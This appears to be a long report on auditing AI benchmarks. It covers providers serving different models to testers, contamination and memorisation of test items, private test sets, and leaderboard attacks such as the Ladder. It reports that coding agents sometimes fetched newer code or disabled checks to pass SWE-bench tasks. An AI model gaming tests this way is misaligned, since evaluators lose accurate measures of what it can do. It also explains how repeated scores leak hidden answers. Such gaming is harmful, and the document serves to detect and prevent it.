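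A trivial formatting fault can also look like fraud. On one Mistral endpoint hosted by Hugging Face, model equality testing, the older test, flagged a different model in every trial, while the rank-based test mostly found no difference. Zhu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a missing space at the start of each reply, which had shifted every position in the comparison. After they restored the space, model equality testing flagged a different model in only 21% of trials.

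Providers also update their models and software without telling anyone. If the evaluator tests from its own account on Monday and from the anonymous one on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like special treatment. Alternating requests between the two accounts within the same hour solves most of this problem. A provider that introduces an update gradually may still give two customers different versions on the same day, so the evaluator can repeat the test a few weeks later, when any gap caused by the update should have disappeared.

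The two accounts also have to use the same product. Encarnación and colleagues compared GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website with the same model through OpenAI's programming interface, using 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench. With web search off, the website was 2.8 points less accurate on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench. With search on, it was 3.8 points more accurate on SafetyBench. The website adds its own instructions and moderation, so a gap like this can occur even if the provider doesn't recognize the benchmark. The study was small for detecting gaps of this size, and without search only the SafetyBench gap was statistically significant. Still, an evaluator who compared the website with the programming interface could mistake a gap of about 3 points for cheating.

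### Why a clean result proves little

If a model is open, an auditor can run a reference copy and check whether its replies to ordinary-looking prompts match the provider's. If they do, customers who send similar prompts are probably getting the advertised model, though it may be mildly compressed.

A closed model offers no such copy, so although KBF and IRIS can compare a reseller of Claude with Anthropic's own endpoint, nobody outside Anthropic can check that endpoint against anything more authoritative. An evaluator can still use the same tests to compare two accounts, two dates or two cloud platforms. This directly tests whether testers and customers get the same service, and it takes far fewer requests than comparing benchmark scores. If the replies differ and the innocent causes don't explain the difference, the evaluator has found a real inconsistency. If the replies match, both accounts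 are getting the same model for those prompts, though it may not be the model that earned the published score.

A rule that depends only on a prompt's wording is especially hard to expose by comparing two accounts, because the provider would give both accounts the cheap model for ordinary prompts and the good model for GPQA-Diamond. An evaluator could try attaching the same obscure question from KBF to a benchmark item and to an everyday request. If the provider chooses a model based on the whole prompt, the two answers would come from different models and should often disagree. The evaluator would first have to test this method on an open model that it runs itself, because the surrounding text alone might change the answers.

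A clean result also covers only the kind of request the auditor sent. Suppose a test could always tell which model wrote a reply. If 300 ordinary-looking requests all came back from the right model, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the provider diverts fewer than 1% of such requests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The auditor still wouldn't know which model handles long documents, other languages, requests at busy hours or customers on a cheaper plan. Real tests are also much less precise. To learn more, outsiders need the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware that can attest which software is running.

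## Comparing scores on known and unseen questions

If a model's score on a public test set is inflated, the model should do worse on new questions of the same kind. An evaluator can check this by writing new questions that match the public ones in subject, format and difficulty, then running the model on both sets. A drop from 85% on the public set to 75% on the new one means either that something inflated the first score or that the new questions are harder.

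To tell these apart, the evaluator also runs both sets on a reference model that can't have known the old questions, such as one whose training ended before anyone published them. The gap is then

$$G = (\text{old}_{\text{suspect}} - \text{new}_{\text{suspect}}) - (\text{old}_{\text{reference}} - \text{new}_{\text{reference}})$$

Suppose the suspect's score drops from 85% to 75% and the reference's from 80% to 76%. The reference's drop suggests that the new questions lower a model's score by about four points, so $G$ is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

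*CoEval* (2026), a paper on ranking models without published benchmarks, describes a test in which researchers deliberately contaminated a very small model by training it to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the researchers treated as uncontaminated, scored 84.5% and 81%. $G$ is therefore 26 − 3.5 = 22.5 points. The small model ranked above GPT-4o mini on the public questions, even though GPT-4o mini was the better model. GPT-4o mini may also have seen some of the public questions, in which case 22.5 is an underestimate.

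A gap has to be fairly large before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 200 old and 200 new questions and scores near 80%, $G$ has a standard error of up to 5.7 points, so chance could easily produce the six-point gap in the first example.

### Why difficulty is the weak point

Even questions from the same writers can differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 held-out ones. Across 28 models, scores averaged 3.8 points lower on the public items than on the held-out ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The researchers don't present this as a test for contamination. With only 30 public items, a few hard ones could account for the whole difference.

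A reference model corrects for this only if harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, and they usually don't. If the new questions halve each model's odds of answering correctly, a model that scored 95% on the old set goes from odds of 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, or 90.5%. A model that scored 60% goes from 1.5 to 1 to 0.75 to 1, or 42.9%. The first loses 4.5 points and the second 17.1, although neither memorised anything. If the stronger model is the one suspected of memorising, $G$ would be −12.6, so the comparison could hide nearly 13 points of real inflation.

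A model too old to have seen the old questions is usually weaker than the model under suspicion, which makes the two hard to compare. An evaluator can test several reference models of different strengths and measure how the drop in score from old to new questions varies with skill. The evaluator can also give a mixture of old and new questions to people who have seen neither.

A comparison can be badly misleading if the known and unseen questions aren't matched for difficulty. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier, possibly contaminated tests. According to *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch. But the tasks are also very hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored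 only 32%. A weak model can therefore score zero on DeepSWE without having memorised the easier tasks in other benchmarks.

### When researchers rebuilt old tests

Image researchers used this method before large language models were common. They made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures, then ran existing models on them. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, recounts that accuracy was noticeably lower on the new pictures, but the models stayed in largely the same order. Many researchers concluded that years of reusing the old pictures had caused little overfitting, and that accuracy fell because the new pictures differed slightly from the old. The stable order supports this, since models that had exploited the old test more than others should have lost more accuracy on the new one.

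Language models learn from much of the web, so they are more likely to have seen published test questions than new ones. GSM1k is a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on the two sets correlate, but Talwar cautions that the correlation may not be enough to estimate how well a model does on new problems.

A high correlation between old and new scores also gives little protection against a single dishonest provider. If 19 models lose three points on the new questions and one loses 15, the old ranking will still look broadly right, but it will mislead that provider's customers.

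Talwar also proves that when a model may have seen a test, its answers to that test are enough to measure it only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all of its use. His example is a transit agency's chatbot, which passengers constantly ask what a monthly pass costs. It doesn't matter if the chatbot memorised the answer. If 500 such questions make up 90% of what passengers ask, its accuracy on those 500 determines its overall accuracy to within ten points. But hardly any customer will ask one of GPQA-Diamond's 198 science questions, so in the worst case a perfect score could come from a model that can't answer any other science question.

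### Evidence from current models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a comparison called MaxxBench on two recent Chinese models. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, along with the tests that grade them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The researchers take the drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign of overfitting. They may be right, but they didn't test a model that couldn't have known the original tasks. With DeepSeek as the reference, Kimi's $G$ is only 2.5 points. The other 13.3 points of Kimi's drop could come from overfitting in both models or from changes that made the tasks harder.

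Knowledge that a model could only have learned from the test is more direct evidence. Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, grades solutions with hidden tests. In a replication of earlier work by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the older Kimi K3. In a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model could list the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked.

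An automatic judge identified these cases, and some could be good guesses, since music textbooks give standard vocal ranges. In a stronger test, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task's instructions to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule. A model that had only guessed the rule should have dropped it after the edit.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tests four open base models, which continue text and haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its correct answer, when none of it was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash reproduced 96.3% of the coding benchmark HumanEval this way, including a typo ("examble"), and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek V4 Flash reproduced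 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four. But this correction is very harsh, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, for example, it cut ERNIE's score from 91.21% to 17.21%. Only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so the model got about 86% of those right (17.21 / 19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. This six-point difference is far smaller than the 74-point correction, but it may understate the effect, because the model could have trained on questions it didn't recite. The recitations are very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on the test, but measuring how much that raised its score would take new, matched questions.

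### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and must write a code change, which automated tests grade. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and selected 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and leaked tasks.

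OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function name, so they rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

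The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

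OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the task's number, description, tests and correct fix. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered, and it could change the instructions or write the start of the model's reply. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

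- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of the description, and produced the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received little more than a task number, and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames.

OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use these examples to calculate how much recall raised each score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, but this is a rough guide to the effect of memory at best, because some could be lucky guesses and memory could have helped on other tasks.

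Faulty tests also make memorisation more valuable. An overly strict test lowers the score of a model that fixes the bug in its own way, but not of a model that remembers the official fix.

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, which cut the scores of the top five agents by 14.56 points on average and changed the rank of every agent in the top 30. If these new tests are fair, even a model that had memorised nothing would score lower on a carefully graded new benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified.

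OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It found fewer signs of leakage there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But in July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The sound tasks can account for at most about 70 of those 80.3 points, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

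Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI didn't publish the verdicts on individual tasks from either audit. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. SWE-bench Verified remains widely used, and in October 2026 *TestJack* still called it the de facto standard for testing coding agents.

### The rephrased GPQA questions

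In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model, and made most of its training data public. People who examined the data found rephrased questions from GPQA, including GPQA-Diamond, in English and in German translation. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium wanted to train the model on rephrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, and its software selected data by label. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels the whole test "train", so the software included it.

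Nobody had noticed anything odd during training, when the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much as its scores on other tests did. At release, the consortium had reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture. It is unclear how much of that lead came from the rephrased questions.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results and said the ranking of the models didn't change. Ellamind, a member company, also confirmed the results with its own withheld questions, though an outside check would be more convincing.

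The usual checks could easily have missed this. A model trained on rephrased questions may never reproduce the originals, so the strict matching that exposed ERNIE could find nothing. Rewording the test might not lower the score either, because the model was already trained on reworded versions.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Memorisation, overfitting, conditional serving and harder new questions can all produce the same gap. The table shows what further checks would typically find in each case.

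| Cause | Search of training data | Same weights on the evaluator's computers | Old questions in new words | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Finds them or close variants | Gap remains | Score usually falls | May contain details missing from the task |
| Overfitting without seen questions | Finds nothing | Gap remains | Score falls little if the format stays the same | Look normal |
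| Conditional serving | Finds nothing | Gap disappears | Score falls if the provider matches wording, but perhaps not if it matches meaning | May change in style or length |
| Harder new questions | Finds nothing | Gap remains | Score stays about the same | Look normal |

Overfitting to the old questions looks almost the same as the new questions being harder, since both lower a model's score on the new ones. Testing a reference model separates the two explanations, because its score should also fall if the new questions are harder, but not if the suspected model's developer overfitted to the old ones.

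The first two checks are the most informative, but they need open training data and open weights. For a closed model, an outsider can use only the last two. Also asking the questions from anonymous accounts helps only if the provider takes into account who is asking.

Shuffling the four answers in a multiple-choice question is safer than rewording it, because the scientific content stays the same. Talwar cites a study in which shuffling alone lowered scores significantly on several benchmarks. A model that has memorised "C" will fail when the right answer moves to A, but so will a model that tends to favour certain positions.

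Transcripts can show that an agent looked up an answer during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warns that an old bug may have a published fix, which agents can retrieve from the web or the project's history. A newly written task has no published fix, so look-ups can also make scores higher on old tasks than on new ones. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past transcripts for cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by fetching newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs, and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. Those rates are far too low to explain a ten-point gap, though they are minimums and newer agents may behave differently. Transcripts may also fail to show when a model remembered the fix.

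### Why a zero gap is also inconclusive

Even if the old and new scores match, the old score may be inflated, because the new questions may be easier and so offset the effect of memorisation. In AusClinBench, scores were 3.8 points lower on the public items. If memorisation had added 3.8 points to them, the two scores would have matched and the inflation would have been hidden.

The subtraction can also hide a problem if the reference model has seen the old questions. For example, if both the reference and the suspect model gain eight points from having seen them, the gains cancel and $G$ is zero. This is quite likely when the reference is another recent model, because many developers train on the same web pages.

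The comparison also finds nothing if the provider recognises the evaluator's account or anything resembling an exam, because both scores then rise equally.

A small test may also miss a real gap. With 200 old and 200 new questions, the 95% margin of error on $G$ can be as large as 11 points either way, so a measured gap of zero would be compatible with ten points of inflation. Quadrupling both sets would halve the margin, but the evaluator would have to write 800 new questions.

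## Keeping the test questions private

Comparing scores on known and unseen questions works only if the unseen questions stay private. How well they stay private depends largely on whether the evaluator sends them to the provider or runs the model itself.

### Who holds the questions and who runs the model

Some evaluators publish a small sample of their questions and hide the rest. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) describe a test of how well models know 30 languages. Their employer, RWS TrainAI, keeps the scored questions private and publishes a leaderboard and a few unscored examples.

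ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has several levels of secrecy. In its second version, anyone can download the practice puzzles. The organisers test commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, which the models' providers therefore receive. The organisers keep a private set of another 120 for a competition in which entrants' programs run without internet access.

Other test sets are fully private. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards using unpublished questions. NIST, the US standards agency, does the same for face recognition. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see.

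| Panel | Who holds the questions | Who runs the model | What the public sees | How questions or answers can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-GATE | RWS TrainAI | Usually the provider | Scores and example questions | Requests to the tested models and to the models that grade them |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | The organisers | The provider | Scores and practice puzzles | Requests to the provider |
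| ARC-AGI, private set | The organisers | The competition's host, offline | Scores and practice puzzles | Repeated scores |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Usually the provider | Scores, subject areas and methods | Requests to the provider, or staff who also write training data |
| NIST's face-recognition tests | NIST | NIST | Error rates, test protocols and detailed reports | Repeated scores, or an insider |

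NIST's design protects the questions best, because the developer gets back only results. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after a test ends. But AI companies rarely hand over their strongest models, so most private tests of language models send their questions through the provider's endpoint, where the provider can log them. Scale AI tries to limit this problem by excluding models that may already have been exposed to its prompts this way.

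Grading can expose the questions to more companies. In M-GATE, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and then models from three providers compare the result with the original, so those three companies also receive the private sentence. M-GATE's linguists also chose the grammar questions that were hardest for leading models, so they presumably showed the candidate questions to those models before the test began.

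### Why hiding the questions helps

Hiding the questions makes cheating less worthwhile. Suppose a developer can raise its score by one point either by spending $5 million on real improvement or, if the questions are public, by spending $1 million to train on them. If the developer knows only a tenth of the questions, the same $1 million raises its score by only a tenth of a point. A full point would then cost $10 million, twice as much as real improvement.

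Truong and colleagues connect this to two bodies of theory. One is *strategic classification*, a branch of machine-learning theory in which one side chooses a scoring rule and the other then decides how much effort to put into changing its behaviour to score better. Braverman and Garg (2020) showed that the best rule has to include some randomness, if "best" means the rule's accuracy minus the total effort people put into satisfying it. Truong and colleagues liken this to a hidden test set that changes between runs, since the same model could then get a different score each time. A hidden panel that never changes fits the theory less well, because a provider that logged the questions on the first run faces no randomness on the second.

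*Contract theory*, a branch of economics, studies how to reward people for their performance. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analysed a scheme in which the person setting the reward chooses at random between two sets of weights and doesn't reveal the choice. Suppose a benchmark combines coding and chemistry, and a developer can add ten points between the two subjects. If coding is known to count for 90%, the developer puts everything into coding and gains nine points. If a coin toss decides which subject counts for 90%, putting everything into coding gains either nine points or one, while splitting the effort equally gains five for certain. The average is the same, so a developer that dislikes risk will improve both subjects. Ederer and colleagues found that this scheme can beat the best transparent one when the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which subject it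 can improve more easily.

An evaluator can also leave part of the scoring undecided. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) showed that when some aspects of performance can't be verified, it is often best not to specify others in advance, even verifiable ones. For example, a regulator might announce a safety test before choosing the pass mark. If it chose the mark and hid it, developers could try to guess it.

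Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues cite work showing that people who share information can work out a hidden rule together, which gives well-connected groups an advantage. Similarly, a developer that tests dozens of AI models on a private panel learns more about it than a startup that tests one. Another result is that hiding a rule can make it less accurate if its designer doesn't know what people believe about it. In most of the theoretical models that Truong and colleagues review, some secrecy helps against gaming, but the conclusions depend on assumptions about who knows what and when.

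### What to hide and what to publish

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions and answer key, and making its design public. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades.

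This division is sensible because a buyer can judge whether a chemistry test is relevant without seeing the individual questions. But Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about the scoring rules, which they treat as private content in one place and public design in another. The theory gives a reason to hide the weights before a test, but no strong reason to hide them afterward. An evaluator could fix the weights in advance, keep them secret during the test and publish them with the results. Developers couldn't tailor their models to the weights, and readers could still check how the scores were calculated. The evaluator would need new weights for the next round.

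### How scores reveal hidden answers

A developer can fit a model to a panel it never sees, because every score contains some information about the answers. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has dealt with this problem for years. In a typical competition, entrants can see the test questions but not the answers. They submit answers repeatedly and get a score each time. Kaggle calculates these scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another, since entrants may have overfitted to the first.

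*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test with $n$ yes/no questions, the attacker submits $k$ sets of random answers and keeps the roughly half that score at least 50%. The attacker then answers each question with the most common answer among the kept sets.

The kept sets beat 50% only slightly, by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, but a vote among many of them adds up these small advantages. On any one question, the number of correct votes exceeds half by about $(k/2)(0.4/\sqrt{n})$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/2}/2$. Dividing the first by the second and applying the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ gives the attacker's approximate score:

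$$\text{score} \approx \Phi\!\left(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

With 200 questions and 100 submissions, the score is $\Phi(0.40)$, or about 66%. On new questions, the attacker would still get 50%.

A developer could carry out this attack with a model that picks answers according to a hash of each question, but ordinary tuning is the more realistic danger. If a developer keeps a change only when it raises the model's score on the hidden test, it can end up keeping changes that raised the score by luck, and these gains accumulate over repeated rounds.

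The damage is much smaller if the developer chooses all its models before seeing any scores. For $k$ such models,

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$. The table compares this limit with the attack on a test of 4,000 yes/no questions.

| Submissions | Largest error if chosen in advance, with 95% confidence | Inflation from the attack |
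|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 4,000 | 3.9 points | 21 points |

For $k$ models chosen in advance and scored on $n$ questions, the error grows very slowly with $k$, as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. When each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard of 4,000 questions. Ordinary scoring became strongly biased, while the same submissions still scored near 50% on 8,000 questions that the leaderboard didn't use.

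ARC-AGI's organisers have worried that repeated scoring could reveal information about their private test set. The first version's private set had only 100 puzzles and stayed the same from 2020. In their 2024 technical report, François Chollet and colleagues estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on it. They gave this as a reason to replace the puzzles, not as proof that anyone had exploited the scores.

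### Telling developers less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and the developer's best score is 71%. If a new version gets 71.4%, the developer sees 71% again. If it gets 72.6%, the developer sees 73%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest point.

This works because the developer can learn only from announcements, and there can't be many of them. With a one-point margin, a score can rise at most about 100 times between 0 and 100%, however many versions the developer submits. The error on the best score is therefore at most on the order of

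$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even for models chosen in advance.

The guarantee is too loose to use directly on a panel of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, the full formula guarantees only that the error is below about 22 points, which is worse than the 11 points the attack achieves against ordinary scoring. But the limit rises only to about 26 points with a million submissions. In the simulation, the Ladder did far better than its guarantee, with an error no larger than chance would produce. The simulated version set the margin automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best.

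*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another approach, the reusable holdout, which suits a panel with a public sample. Developers can use the public data however they like. For each new model, the evaluator compares its scores on the public and hidden data. If the two are close, the evaluator just confirms the public score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator releases the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The threshold is also slightly random, so a developer can't find the exact hidden score by testing models near the threshold.

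For example, a model might score 78% on the public questions and 77% on the hidden ones. With a threshold of four points, the developer would receive only confirmation of the 78% score. If the hidden score were 70%, the developer would receive a slightly altered figure, such as 70.6%. Once the developer had used up its budget, it would get no more answers.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data. They gave 20,000 imaginary people 10,000 random characteristics each and assigned each person to one of two classes by chance, so nothing could predict the class better than a coin toss. They split the people into a training half and a holdout half, selected the 500 characteristics that seemed most predictive in training and also passed a check on the holdout, and combined them to predict the class. The predictions appeared more than 63% accurate on the ordinary holdout. The reusable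 holdout prevented this overfitting, although its accuracy estimates could be off by up to about four percentage points.

In theory, the number of queries a developer can make grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the paper's formula are so large that answering 100 queries to within five points, while allowing for one overfitted model, takes about 5.5 million hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. An evaluator with 500 hidden questions can still use the method, but the proof's guarantee won't apply.

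Real developers may also do less damage than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition about photo quality and found little overfitting. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary method, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a hidden score only to check for a clear improvement already behave much as the Ladder would force them to.

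### Rules for running a private panel

The simplest protection is to limit how many scores a developer receives. With $k$ submissions, the attack inflates a score near 50% by about $0.45\sqrt{k}$ standard errors, whatever the size of the panel. Five submissions inflate the score by roughly one standard error, and twenty by roughly two. An evaluator can run a model many more times to reduce noise, as long as the developer sees only the average.

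The limit has to apply to the whole company. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when someone uses several accounts on the Ladder, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a developer had ten accounts, the panel would need to be about ten times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest a safer version of the Ladder that compares each submission with the current holder of every place on the leaderboard, so it doesn't matter who sent the submission.

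Rounding the scores offers limited protection. The attack still works when the leaderboard rounds to the nearest $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about seven percentage points on a 200-question panel, and few readers would accept a coarser score. Withholding small improvements, as the Ladder does, protects the answers better. For a model already on sale, the evaluator can publish one exact score and give the developer no scores for the versions it tried during development. A regulator that needs only a pass or a fail can release just that result.

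The evaluator should also not tell developers which questions a model got right. With item-by-item results, a developer can learn the whole key to a four-option test from three submissions, one answering A to every question, one answering B, and one answering C. A total score on 200 questions can take only 201 values, so it reveals at most $\log_2 201 \approx 7.7$ bits. The full key contains 400 bits, so a developer would need at least 53 submissions to learn all of it from total scores.

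These rules help most when the evaluator runs the model, as NIST does. If the provider runs it, the provider can log the questions and work out the answers without the scores.

### Can outsiders trust a private evaluator?

Secrecy protects a test from developers, but it means everyone else has to trust the evaluator. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models. A company that sells training data and runs tests has a financial reason to write tests that its customers do well on. Even if it acts honestly, its training data and test questions may resemble each other, and the same experts may write the training examples and later grade the answers. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of favouritism in Scale AI's SEAL rankings at the time.

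To simulate the problem of shared experts, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the staff of two rival data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' answers to 805 new requests. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the same copy 49.3% of the time.

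Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges favoured their own side, by 10.5% and 12.9%, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The experiment therefore shows that the judges disagreed, but not which one was biased. If the copies were equally good, Claude was biased and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. If the Claude-trained copy was better, GPT-4o may have been the biased one. The judges were also models, not people. The concern about bias is still reasonable for tests that depend on a grader's taste. It matters less for questions with a fixed answer, although the evaluator could still choose topics that suit its customers.

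The best-known dispute about a private benchmark concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that critics objected to the delay. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and acknowledged that Epoch AI itself should have been more open.

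Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which areas of mathematics to work on. Competitors without access couldn't do this, so the comparison between companies was unfair even if OpenAI kept its promise.

Epoch AI's answer was a holdout of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on these than on the other 250 or so would suggest that a model had benefited from the solutions. With scores near 25%, however, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so the holdout could reveal that a model had memorised most of the solutions but would probably not reveal a five-point advantage.

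Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and that companies separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as banks do to prevent conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also say who has seen the questions, because readers can't learn this from financial disclosures.

Honest evaluators make mistakes too, and outsiders can't find errors in an answer key they can't see. OpenAI's audits found faults in a large share of the SWE-bench tasks it examined, and outsiders could look at the tasks because they were published. If the tasks had been private, only the evaluator could have checked them. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends sharing the records of test runs where possible. When people discovered that agents could find solutions in the history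 of SWE-bench's code, they could check the published records to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

For a private panel, CAISI suggests sharing records for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. A fairly small subset is enough to reveal a serious problem. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of 50 will contain five faulty ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The sample has to be random, though, because readers can't use examples that an evaluator has picked to illustrate the format, like M-GATE's, to estimate how many of the other questions are faulty.

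*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also objects that private tests are hard to verify, and proposes a way to publish the questions without letting models learn from them. A language model turns a question into a large set of internal numbers before it answers. It can answer from these numbers alone, but training on the question requires the original words. The evaluator would therefore publish the numbers for one widely used model, along with the answers, and other developers would translate them into a form their own models can use.

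This would need further disguise, because some of the numbers depend only on a single word and its position. Anyone with the first model's weights could probably recover the text by trying every word in the model's vocabulary. The method also doesn't prevent benchmark recognition, because a provider could download the published numbers and recognize any request containing them as a test.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

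Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, question whether hiding the questions keeps a benchmark useful. They studied 60 benchmarks to see which had become *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close together that the test can no longer separate them. They compared the scores of the first and fifth models, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of the difference:

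$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

An $S$ near 1 means the top models are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. They conclude that evaluators shouldn't rely on private test sets alone.

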